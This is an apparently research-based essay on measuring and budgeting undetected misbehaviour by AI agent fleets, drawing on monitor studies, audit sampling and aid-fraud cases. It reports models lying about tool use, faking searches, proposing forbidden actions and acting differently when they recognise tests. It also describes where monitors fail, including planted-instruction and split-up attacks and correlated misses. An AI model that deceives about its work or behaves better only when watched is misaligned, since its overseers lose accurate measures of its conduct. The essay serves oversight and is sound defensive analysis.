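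When the instructions stated the limits, none of the three agents even proposed a forbidden action in 384 reruns of the tasks. Writing down what an agent may touch reduced both the base rate and the miss rate, and may help a failure budget more than a better monitor would. This is a best case, because Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, and real instructions will have gaps. Clear rules also didn't guarantee enforcement. In one run, Codex's monitor rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them.

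### What monitoring costs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations, rather than agents' actions, for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They provide the best-documented drop in the compute needed for monitoring. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates from 1,000 sampled exchanges that the first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead of the new version at about 1%.

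*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic achieved this. Anthropic first put a smaller model in front of the main monitor and passed on only the suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic. The smaller model used a third as much computing per exchange as the main monitor, but because it read every exchange, it still accounted for about 77% of the two models' total computing. Anthropic then replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal values that the guarded model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computing and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The final system uses 3.5% as much computing as the earlier version and refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. It also held up better against attackers.

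Agent monitoring will not necessarily come to need as little computing. A probe needs access to the model's internal computations, which a company that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't have. Weapons questions are also a narrow subject, whereas whether an agent's action is acceptable can depend on everything the user has said. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, notes that OpenAI monitors all tool use in the external deployment of its Astra model and describes the computing required as significant.

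Much of the cost of monitoring depends on how much the monitor rereads. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor that looks only at the latest message reads each message once, while the cost of rereading the whole conversation at every step grows with the square of its length. For 100 messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads everything processes about 50 times as much text. Asking the monitor to reason step by step makes its output 10 to 100 times longer.

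Computing is only part of the cost of monitoring AI agents. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, also count the cost of storing detailed logs and having qualified people review the alerts. In their example, a bank uses agents to sign up customers, and a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. They argue that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and should instead monitor high-stakes agents closely and the others lightly. The marginal rule leads to the same conclusion.

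For some actions, no human review can pay for itself. Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, studied agents that buy online services, where the median payment was $0.007. One human review costs 143 times as much, or about $1. Even if a reviewer knew for certain that such a payment was fraudulent, stopping it would save less than a cent. Human review makes sense here only for patterns across many payments, or for unusually large ones. (Both authors work for a company that sells payment services for agents.)

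### Catch rates at a fixed audit budget

A catch rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate, because any monitor can catch more problems by flagging more. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) makes this point about its own automated code auditor, which caught 30% of problems with a 16% false alarm rate.

Researchers have often summarised a monitor by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) objects that this figure averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. Its alternative is the cap on false alarms described earlier, with a budget α and a threshold t that solves

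maximise R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α,

where R₁ is the catch rate and R₀ the false alarm rate. This matches the position of a company that knows how many flags its reviewers can handle. It is also practical, since a company can set the threshold using harmless actions alone, and it has plenty of those.

Pramod and colleagues set the false alarm budget, α, at 10% of harmless transcripts. One of their monitors read the whole conversation and judged what the tasks added up to. It caught 96% of attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps. It couldn't meet the budget on attacks that planted instructions in material the agent read, where its lowest possible false alarm rate was 63%.

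The reason is how the monitor scores transcripts, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the harmless transcripts of the planted-instruction test, the agent read the instruction and ignored it. The monitor gave 63% of these the top score, apparently because the conversation contained something alarming. No threshold can separate transcripts with the same score, so the company would have to flag all of them or none. Pramod and colleagues call this a saturation floor. When they told the monitor to judge the agent's latest action instead, it caught 99.7% of the planted-instruction attacks within the budget and still caught 94% of the split-up attacks.

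Srivastava and Paul had the same problem with a smaller budget. They wanted to block no more than 1% of harmless shopping sessions, but their system blocked 1.5% and 1.9% in two of three trials. Too many harmless sessions shared the highest risk score, so the only threshold that stayed below 1% would have blocked nothing. They also found that the budget has to apply to the whole system, because seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of harmless sessions, together flagged 47%.

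A single catch rate can hide large gaps, even when a system stays within its budget. With a budget for reviewing 10% of harmless sessions, Srivastava and Paul's system caught every case in which a seller provoked duplicate payments, but only 3% of cases in which a genuine seller charged 15% to 70% too much. Fair prices vary by similar amounts, so catching more overcharging would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases. The system did no better than chance on eight of the 20 types of fraud.

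A 10% false alarm budget is far too generous for many real deployments. If the fleet's monitor flagged 10% of harmless actions, reviewers would face 100,000 flags a month, or 25,000 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Testing monitors at much smaller budgets takes far more harmless examples than most benchmarks contain. Pramod and colleagues had 583 harmless transcripts for the split-up attacks, so a 0.1% budget would allow less than one false alarm. Even in Anthropic's sample of 10,000 tool calls, the 0.4% false alarm rate is only about 40 alarms.

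## How can undetected misbehaviour be measured?

Because a company can't count its monitor's misses, it has to estimate them. It can audit unflagged actions at random, plant bad actions and see how many the monitor catches, compare the findings of two separate checks, or wait for harm to surface. All of these methods have biases, most of which make a fleet look safer than it is.

### Random audits and the rule of three

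An auditor draws unflagged actions at random, and the share of bad ones in the sample estimates the share among all unflagged actions. If the monitor works well, the auditor will usually find no bad actions. A sample with none puts an upper limit on the rate but doesn't show that it is zero.

Suppose a share p of the unflagged actions is bad. One random audit comes up clean with probability 1 − p, and n audits all come up clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5% for some value of p, the auditor can rule that value out with 95% confidence. The boundary lies where

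(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. If n audits are all clean, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Ceiling on the undetected rate | Clean audits needed | Cost at $2 each | Audits needed if auditors catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $60,000 | 37,500 |
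| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $600,000 | 375,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | $6,000,000 | 3,750,000 |

The last column divides n by 0.8 because auditors who catch 80% of the bad actions they review will find them at a rate of only 0.8p. If auditors caught 13.6%, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the loosest ceiling would require about 220,000 clean audits. The strictest ceiling would require auditors to check everything the fleet did in three months, even if they missed nothing.

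A fleet can fail this test even when it is well within its ceiling. If the true undetected rate is one in 100,000, the fleet passes the 30,000-audit test with no finding about 74% of the time (e^−0.3). Otherwise, auditors find at least one bad action and the company can't claim a ceiling of one in 10,000, even though the true rate is a tenth of that. A test that allows one finding needs about 47,400 audits, and the same fleet passes it 92% of the time. The company has to choose the larger test before it starts. If it begins with 30,000 audits and extends the sample only after a finding, a fleet right at the ceiling passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

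The ceiling of fifteen misses a month suggested earlier for this fleet is far stricter than one in 10,000. Showing that the fleet meets it would take about 200,000 clean audits, and a fleet that averaged ten misses a month would pass only about one time in seven. Random audits on an affordable scale can show that the company isn't missing hundreds of bad actions a month, but not whether it is missing ten or fifteen.

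### Audit sampling in practice

Financial auditors have long worked this way. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies. Before testing a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment, the auditor sets a "tolerable rate" of deviations. In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%. A sample of 60 items with no deviations is good enough, but two or more deviations would be too many. The sample of 60 fits the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. A ceiling of one in 10,000 is 500 times stricter and needs a sample 500 times as large.

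The standard also warns against sampling from the wrong population. An auditor can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones, but might find them by sampling shipping documents. Likewise, a sample of the actions that a monitor has scored gives no information about actions that bypass it, such as the project-file edits that Claude Code's auto mode exempts from checks. The sample should come from a log of everything the agent did.

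Two more of the PCAOB's rules would suit audits of agents. If an auditor can't examine a selected item, it ordinarily counts as a deviation, so missing logs would not be counted as clean. And where a single error could exceed the tolerable amount, the auditor should examine every item instead of sampling. Auditing all of the fleet's roughly 8,000 irreversible actions a month would cost about $16,000 at $2 each.

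YouTube is a closer precedent because it judges content at a huge scale and violations are rare. Google's *Transparency Report* publishes a "violative view rate", the estimated share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules. The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. Barnett (2021) describes the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google paid for. A classifier scores videos for risk, and YouTube sorts views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without one. Reviewers judge about 4,000 sampled views a day. YouTube samples the riskier groups more heavily, then weights the results by each group's share of views. It also waits 14 days after the end of a quarter so that reviewers' mistakes can be found.

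Weighted sampling would help the fleet moderately. In the earlier example, the most suspicious 1% of unflagged actions contain half the misses. Sending about 9% of the audits to that group would give the same precision with about 40% fewer audits. The saving is limited because the other half of the misses are scattered among 986,000 actions, and only a big sample can find them. YouTube reviews nearly 1.5 million views a year. The same number of random audits on the fleet would find about 15 misses, which is consistent with a true figure anywhere from 8 to 25.

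Barnett did not assess the quality of the reviewers' decisions, and reviewers' errors matter more as violations become rarer. If auditors mistook one harmless action in 10,000 for a violation, an audit of 100,000 of the fleet's unflagged actions would produce about ten false findings and one true one. Somebody should therefore recheck every finding before it counts against the budget.

The measured rate also depends on how a violation is defined. Google notes in *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of revisions to its reporting, that stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the violative view rate in early 2025. An AI company that tightens its rules for agents will see the same effect, so it should rejudge some old samples under the new rules before concluding that the agents have become worse.

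### Planted test cases

Airports test their baggage screeners by using software to add the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat, then reveals that it was fictitious. Because the airport knows which threats it planted, it can count the misses directly. An AI company can do the same by adding simulated bad actions to the activity its monitor reviews, while making sure that none of them can run.

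If the monitor misses 100 of 1,000 planted actions, its miss rate on them is 10%, give or take two percentage points. That is far cheaper than searching for real misses. To turn it into a number of misses, the company also needs D, the number of real bad actions that the monitor caught. With a miss rate of m, the number missed is

D × m/(1 − m),

which for the fleet is 90 × 0.1/0.9, or ten. Planted tests would also expose the deterioration that detection counts hid earlier, when the monitor's miss rate rose to 50% and its catches fell from 90 to 50. The formula then gives 50 misses.

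Planted cases have a weakness, which is that they cover only the kinds of misbehaviour testers have thought of. As the tests of auto mode showed, a miss rate depends heavily on what the testers count as bad. Suppose planted cases suggest a 10% miss rate, but the true rate on real misbehaviour is 50%. A monitor that catches 90 bad actions would then be missing another 90, when the planted cases would suggest it was missing only 10. OpenAI, comparing test methods, recommends targeted tests for rare but severe risks, and representative samples for learning what problems ordinary use will bring. For a class of action where one failure a year would be too many, planted cases are often the only test with enough bad actions to measure a miss rate.

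Planting bad actions among those sent to auditors shows what share of them the auditors catch, and a figure like an 80% catch rate has to come from this kind of test. Planting also keeps human reviewers alert, since they see bad cases more often than they otherwise would. That is useful, but it means the measured miss rate holds only while the planting continues.

### Comparing two checks

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, works for misbehaviour if two checks examine the same actions independently.

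Suppose a different model reads the fleet's logs at the end of the month and finds 60 bad actions, 54 of which the monitor had already flagged.

| | Found by the second check | Not found by the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 54 | 36 |
| Not flagged by the monitor | 6 | unknown |

The monitor caught 54 of the 60 bad actions that the other check found, or 90%. If it also caught 90% of all the bad actions, its 90 catches imply a total of 100. The two checks together found 96, so four would remain undiscovered. Multiplying the 36 actions that only the monitor found by the six that only the other check found, then dividing by the 54 that both found, also gives four. Because the monitor's miss rate is estimated from only six misses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 20%.

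A worse problem is that the checks are rarely independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why two programs tend to fail together even when separate teams write them. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard and the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Two checks on an agent will likewise catch the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones. Their findings will overlap heavily, and because the formula gives a lower estimate of undiscovered cases when the overlap is larger, that estimate will be too low.

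Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 planted dangerous commands shows how large this error can be. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands and the testers blocked 143, including 137 that auto mode also blocked. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of about 978 from these counts, with 35 missed by both. The number missed by both was actually 110, so the method would have estimated auto mode's miss rate at 4% when it was 11%.

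The estimate can also be too high if the two checks find different kinds of misbehaviour and so share few findings. This may happen when one check reads code and the other monitors network traffic. But checks built on similar models seem more likely to miss the same misbehaviour than to find different kinds, so a company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Harms that surface later

Some misses are discovered through the harm they cause, as when a customer complains about a payment or an engineer finds that a database has lost a table. A company learns of these cases without searching for them, and they are certainly real. It can also correct for delay. If 40% of known past harms surfaced within a month, and four harms from last month's actions have been reported so far, the company can estimate that about ten in total will eventually surface.

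The correction covers only harm that somebody eventually notices. A deleted file gets reported when its owner looks for it, but a copied customer list may never be traced to the agent that copied it. The count therefore omits harms that are hard to notice, much as detected fraud in British aid falls well short of estimated fraud. Reports may also rise only because people have begun to look.

Late discoveries can change a company's view of its systems. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations. In a post about those incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it still struggles to identify the most concerning behaviours reliably before release.

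### The limits of testing for rare failures

The rule of three requires too much testing to be practical when the ceiling is very strict. Two papers from 1993 made this argument about aircraft software, which was commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* starts with the chance of at least one failure in n inputs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure on each input. A flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for over a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

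Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. AI agents partly fit this exception, because a company can run huge numbers of simulated tasks in parallel. But somebody also has to judge whether each result was right, and for agents this costs more than running the tasks.

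Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no other information, a system that has run without failure for a period t₀ has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving a further period t. This chance is one half when t equals t₀. By the same reasoning, after a million clean audits in a row, there is only an even chance that the next million will all be clean.

The usual reply is that evidence about how a system was built can support a stronger claim than the sample alone. Financial auditors do rely on other evidence, and the PCAOB standard offers a model that multiplies the chances that each layer of checking fails. In one of its examples, the other layers are good enough that the auditor can accept a 33% risk of a wrong conclusion from the sample instead of 5%. For the fleet, that would cut the number of clean audits needed from 30,000 to about 11,000. But the multiplication is only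 valid if the layers fail independently, and the experiment with dangerous commands gives reason to doubt that they do.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted the principle but thought it would not close the gap. To claim a typical life of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, an engineer must essentially have believed the claim before the test. A good track record gives limited support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful model releases, the chance that the next one falls short is therefore one in twelve, assuming the new model resembles the old ones.

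In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the pair denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. Computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the tests could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also pointed out that evidence of good design supports the claim that a system has no faults, rather than the claim that it fails at some low rate. This approach seems the most promising for agents. An agent without payment credentials can't make a payment, and an engineer can check its permissions far more easily than auditors can sample a million of its actions. But the argument doesn't help with actions that the agent needs to be able to take.

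Another way to get more information from a small sample is to measure near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, which is informative even when the model answers safely. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries and extrapolated it to much larger numbers of queries. Using 900 queries, they predicted the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the risk in the rest. A factor of ten is good for this kind of forecast but too imprecise for most budgets, since it is the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Both methods also need test queries that resemble real ones.

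### How an update voids old estimates

AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas flight software may stay the same for years. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of lying about tool use rose from 65 to 206.8 per 100,000 responses, while the rate of what they call confirmation hacking fell from 45 to 17.6.

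The researchers predicted such changes by having the new model write the next response in real conversations with the old model. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later observed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

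Across all 20 categories, the assumption that GPT-5.4's rates would match GPT-5.2's was about as accurate as the simulation. But the simulation was more accurate for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and people setting a failure budget most need warning of such changes. Rates also typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, perhaps because OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions during that time. An estimate can therefore go out of date even when no new model is released.

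A cautious company would restart its count of clean audits after every update to the agent or the monitor. If each restart costs $60,000, six updates a year would cost $360,000. The company could not verify a ceiling of one in a million, because the fleet would need three months to take enough actions and the model would change every two months. It can at least rerun planted tests cheaply on a new monitor before switching to it.

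A new kind of misbehaviour can go unnoticed even in a very large sample. With about 700,000 responses, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new behaviour only if it occurred more than about once in 35,000 responses. The rule of three would give a much lower threshold, but they assumed that they might miss a new behaviour until it had appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. If the fleet's misses were all of one new kind, at a rate of one in 100,000, they would fall below this threshold.

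### When a model recognises a test

Tests of an agent's own behaviour have a further bias, because models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of standard tests as tests, depending on the type, and 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

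Developers already discard results when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which withheld full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had shown clear signs of recognising the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic did not trust it to behave the same way in a real case. More recently, Anthropic reported that suspicions of being tested appear significantly more often in Claude Sonnet 5's outputs than in those of earlier models.

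Searching a model's output for remarks about being tested is not a reliable safeguard. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that test prompts could be distinguished from real ones better than chance using the internal numerical values of six open-weight models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign that the model had noticed the test. However, a model may register that a prompt looks like an exam question without changing its behaviour.

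It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. If suspicion caused that difference, tests would understate the danger in real use. But the tasks that made the model suspicious may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. One model reasoned that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, then poured the liquid as instructed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing models' awareness of being tested shifted their behaviour in different directions, so a company can't correct its test results by a standard factor.

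Replaying real conversations can make tests more realistic. When Williams and colleagues did this, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the figure for real use. Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed, so the researchers used another model to imitate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the imitating model had only basic information, a model judging which session was real chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood then and records of past tool responses, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

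Random audits of past work largely avoid this bias, because nothing marks an action as a test when the agent takes it. If an agent misbehaves much less in tests than in audited work of the same kind, the company should base its failure budget on the audits.

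## What has aid delivery learnt from living with fraud?

Some aid organisations already work with something close to a failure budget. GiveDirectly, an American charity that gives unconditional cash to people in extreme poverty, aims to keep annual fraud losses below 0.5% of the money it delivers, and it publishes the result. The figures from 2023 onwards come from its *2024 Risk & Ethics Report* (2025) and *2025 Risk & Ethics Report* (2026).

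| Year | Money delivered | Known loss to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 0.18% |
| 2021 (part of year) | $106.3 million | 0.23% |
| 2022 (first estimate) | $147 million | 1.1% |
| 2023 | – | 0.31% |
| 2024 | $126 million | 0.19% |
| 2025 | $146 million | 0.27% |

GiveDirectly counts bribery and theft that happen after a recipient has the money, which many organisations leave out, but the table covers only the fraud that GiveDirectly found. GiveDirectly (2021) attributed the rise from 0.18% to 0.23% mainly to better detection. A reader replied under the post that such a big improvement in detection in one year suggested there was much more fraud to find. GiveDirectly compares its figures with estimates of 5% from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and 0.5% to 5% from the British government. Those estimates include undetected fraud, so the comparison makes GiveDirectly look better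 than it should.

In 2021 about 80 of GiveDirectly's 750 employees worked only on risk, audits and protecting recipients. Some visited villages under pseudonyms and worked from a secret location. GiveDirectly recovered about 9% of what recipients had lost, and conceded that this did not cover the cost of investigating. It kept investigating partly because the cases revealed patterns. In Rwanda, for example, mobile money agents were overcharging people who withdrew cash, so GiveDirectly began telling recipients the correct fee before their first transfer.

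Only $504 of GiveDirectly's losses in 2021 involved its own staff or partners. A budget based on that record would have allowed almost nothing for theft by staff, which caused the largest loss in its history a year later.

### How staff defeated five checks

GiveDirectly pays people through mobile money accounts, which are tied to a phone's SIM card. Recipients normally register their SIMs with an independent agent. In South Kivu, a remote and insecure province in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), GiveDirectly let its own enrolment staff do this, to spare people a dangerous journey. According to GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), staff registered SIMs in the recipients' names, kept them, and put different SIMs in the recipients' phones. When payments began in late August 2022, the money went to the thieves.

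The programme had five checks, which separate teams were supposed to carry out: a census, a registration visit, an audit before payment, an audit after payment and a follow-up call. If the checks were independent and each missed 30% of thefts, together they would miss only about one in 400. But the main conspirators held senior positions and recruited people in every department, including the auditors and the call centre, who then suppressed complaints from families. The conspirators also picked the most remote villages, where people were least likely to complain.

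The theft lasted about five months. In January 2023, newly hired auditors noticed signs of fraud in another programme in nearby Ituri, before payments there had started. With help from the local prosecutor, GiveDirectly then obtained the phone company's payment records, which confirmed the theft in South Kivu. The conspirators had not recruited the new auditors and could not alter the phone company's records.

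Beasley (2023) reported in *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* that the first estimate of the theft was about $900,000 from a $7 million programme. That is about 13% of the programme's money, compared with a loss of 1.1% across the whole organisation. The 13% figure understates the effect on families, because the $7 million was meant to last two years and GiveDirectly had not yet paid out most of it. The thieves diverted the payments of 1,900 of the 5,191 families, or 37%, and those families lost everything they were due in the first five months.

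GiveDirectly later raised its estimate to just under $1.2 million for all its operations in the country. It had recovered $11,500, about 1% of that.

The theft pushed GiveDirectly over its 0.5% target partly because the organisation is fairly small. If it had delivered ten times as much money that year, the same $900,000 would have added only 0.06 percentage points to the average. A large organisation could lose a third of the payments in one district and still meet its target.

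### The cost of stopping payments

GiveDirectly paused the programme as soon as it suspected fraud. It began restarting payments in February 2024, one village at a time, and expected to reach all 5,191 families by December. It also promised to pay back the 1,900 families whose money had gone missing.

The pause also stopped payments to roughly 3,300 families whose money had been arriving safely. At the planned $40 a month, it withheld about $1.7 million from them over the first 13 months. That is more than the thieves took, although GiveDirectly meant to pay it eventually. If payments had continued, about $76,000 a month would have gone to stolen SIMs and about $132,000 to the right families. Given these numbers, a complete stop was not obviously the better choice. In GiveDirectly's defence, it didn't yet know which SIMs were stolen, and the local staff who would normally find out were under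 suspicion.

The New Humanitarian's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts* draws on interviews with 12 people in the programme. One mother of six had given up her job carrying crates of drinks and borrowed money to start a business, expecting a transfer that never came. The lender took her phone and the title to the family's land, and her husband left when he found out. Other recipients had formed savings groups whose members took turns receiving everyone's contributions. When the payments stopped, those still waiting got nothing, and some went to the police. GiveDirectly said it could not compensate anyone beyond the transfers it had promised.

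Several recipients also disputed the reason for the SIM exception, saying that the trip to a mobile money shop was safe. They had to make the same trip to withdraw cash. GiveDirectly replied that about a quarter of recipients lived one to two hours from the nearest trading centre, but accepted that the exception was a mistake. It had used the same exception in an earlier programme without detecting any fraud, which may have made the exception look safer than it was.

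### Less contact with recipients, more fraud

GiveDirectly's losses were again uneven in 2025. It lost 0.27% overall, but 2.98% in a project for displaced people in the DRC. GiveDirectly blamed selecting and paying recipients remotely, which left its staff with little direct contact with them.

GiveDirectly made a similar change in Malawi, where staff met recipients in person only at the census, rather than at both the census and registration. The share of enrolled people who were ineligible rose to 9.8% in August, and extra verification brought it down to 0.8%. The ineligible people had not yet been paid, so 9.8% is a rate of attempted fraud rather than a loss. The delay between enrolment and payment gave GiveDirectly time to notice the problem and fix it cheaply.

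Its auditors opened 22,038 cases that year. They confirmed half of the 9,519 reports of theft and 29% of the suspected cases of ineligible enrolment. Both rates are far higher than the 2.2% of alarms that were true in the AI fleet example. But in Uganda the auditors confirmed only 1.4% of suspected ineligible enrolments, so they could prove nothing against nearly all the people they investigated for it there.

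GiveDirectly followed up with 17.3% of recipients in 2025. In 2021 it reported following up at least once with 99% of people in its standard programmes, though the two figures may not be fully comparable. GiveDirectly credits a leaner, more targeted audit team with keeping losses low, but known losses could also be low because fewer checks found less of the fraud. If follow-ups had been the only way to find fraud, and the other recipients had lost money at the same rate, the true loss would have been about 1.6%. Those assumptions are extreme, because recipients can also report problems themselves and auditors concentrate on riskier places.

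The charity has been suspicious of low reporting rates before. In 2024 it paid 28,657 people in Nigeria and Bangladesh entirely remotely and received two reports of problems. At its average rate that year of about six safeguarding reports per 1,000 recipients, it would have received around 170. Its board member Paul Niehaus called the reporting rates "implausibly low" and treated them as a problem.

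### Zero tolerance in principle

Many donor governments say they have zero tolerance for corruption. Taken literally, this means investigating and punishing every case, however small. *Donors and "zero tolerance for corruption"*, a 2014 brief from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, concluded that doing so is "neither feasible nor desirable". Donors have no power to prosecute people in the countries where they work, and an investigation can cost more than the contract being investigated. Strict penalties also discourage staff and contractors from reporting corruption, and the paperwork drives away small local organisations.

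U4 still thought the slogan worth keeping because it deters some people and shows that the leadership is serious. It recommended penalties in proportion to the offence, and said field staff should report everything to a central office, which would decide which cases to investigate. U4 also suggested that donors consider lighter penalties for contractors who report their own irregularities, but warned that this could favour big companies with lawyers to negotiate for them.

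In *The basics of corruption risk management*, a paper for the same centre, Johnsøn (2015) goes further, arguing that an agency should set a tolerable level of risk in advance, act only on risks above it, and choose the measures that reduce risk at the lowest cost. The aim is to get the most development from the money, which may mean accepting some corruption. Johnsøn cites Belgium, where the law requires the responsible minister to define how much risk is tolerable, so a named person is answerable for the figure.

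When Norway suspects corruption in an organisation or programme, it generally freezes the funding and then investigates. U4's *Zero tolerance of corruption in international aid* (2020) points out that a total freeze can hurt the people who depend on the aid, as it did in South Kivu, and can stop efforts to find out how far the corruption goes. A total freeze also gives people a reason to invent accusations against an organisation they want to silence. U4 proposed freezing only as much money as the evidence justifies and adjusting the amount as the investigation proceeds.

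### Near-zero reports in British aid

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), which manages most British aid, detected £2.2 million of fraud in 2020–21, or 0.02% of the £9.9 billion it spent. The Public Sector Fraud Authority, which sets the government's counter-fraud standards, estimates that 0.5% to 5% of all government spending is lost to fraud and error. At those rates, the FCDO would have lost between £50 million and £495 million to fraud and error, and would have detected at most about 4% of it. The comparison is rough because, as Civil Service World's *FCDO not proactive enough at tackling overseas aid fraud* notes, the government publishes no estimate for aid itself.

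The authority regards near-zero reports of fraud as a sign of poor value, because either the organisation is not finding its fraud or its controls are so tight that they damage its work. ICAI's *Tackling fraud in UK aid*, a review by Britain's independent aid watchdog, suggests that the main problem was not finding fraud. The department had good procedures for preventing fraud and investigating reports, but put little effort into looking for it. In an earlier ICAI survey of more than 400 staff, specialists and partner organisations, 71% thought it likely that people had no incentive to look for fraud, and 73% thought it likely that people were afraid or had reasons not to report it. Organisations that deliver aid often have to cover the losses they report.

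One organisation that did look for fraud found a lot of it. It passed money from the FCDO and other donors on to smaller organisations, and hired forensic auditors to examine six of them at random. The auditors found suspected fraud in two, with losses of £3.7 million, more than the FCDO had detected across all its spending in 2020–21. One of the two had set up a second company to sell itself services at inflated prices. The invoices looked legitimate, but the auditors visited and found the same people running both companies from the same place. The other had invented progress reports about grants that most of the intended recipients never got, which the auditors discovered by contacting the recipients.

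A sample of only six was enough because fraud was common. A company with AI agents would need far more audits, but it can still copy the method of checking with the people who should have benefited instead of relying on documents that a fraudster had written.

The authority calculated that each £1 the FCDO spent on counter-fraud work recovered £2.70 and prevented £55.71 of losses. The prevention figure depends on a guess about what thieves would otherwise have taken, and both figures are averages rather than marginal returns. Even so, they make it hard to argue that the department was putting too much effort into finding fraud. FCDO (2024) only partially accepted ICAI's recommendation to search for fraud more actively. ICAI (2026) has since reported strong progress on prevention but warned about staff cuts.

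### What happened when auditors checked every road

Aid organisations rarely know how much fraud they miss, so they can't easily tell how much an audit reduces it. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) solved this by measuring the missing money separately from the audits. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money, typically about $8,800. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told 283 randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly check theirs.

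After the villages finished their roads, engineers dug samples out of each one to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. The team had also built test roads without corruption, to allow for materials lost in ordinary construction.

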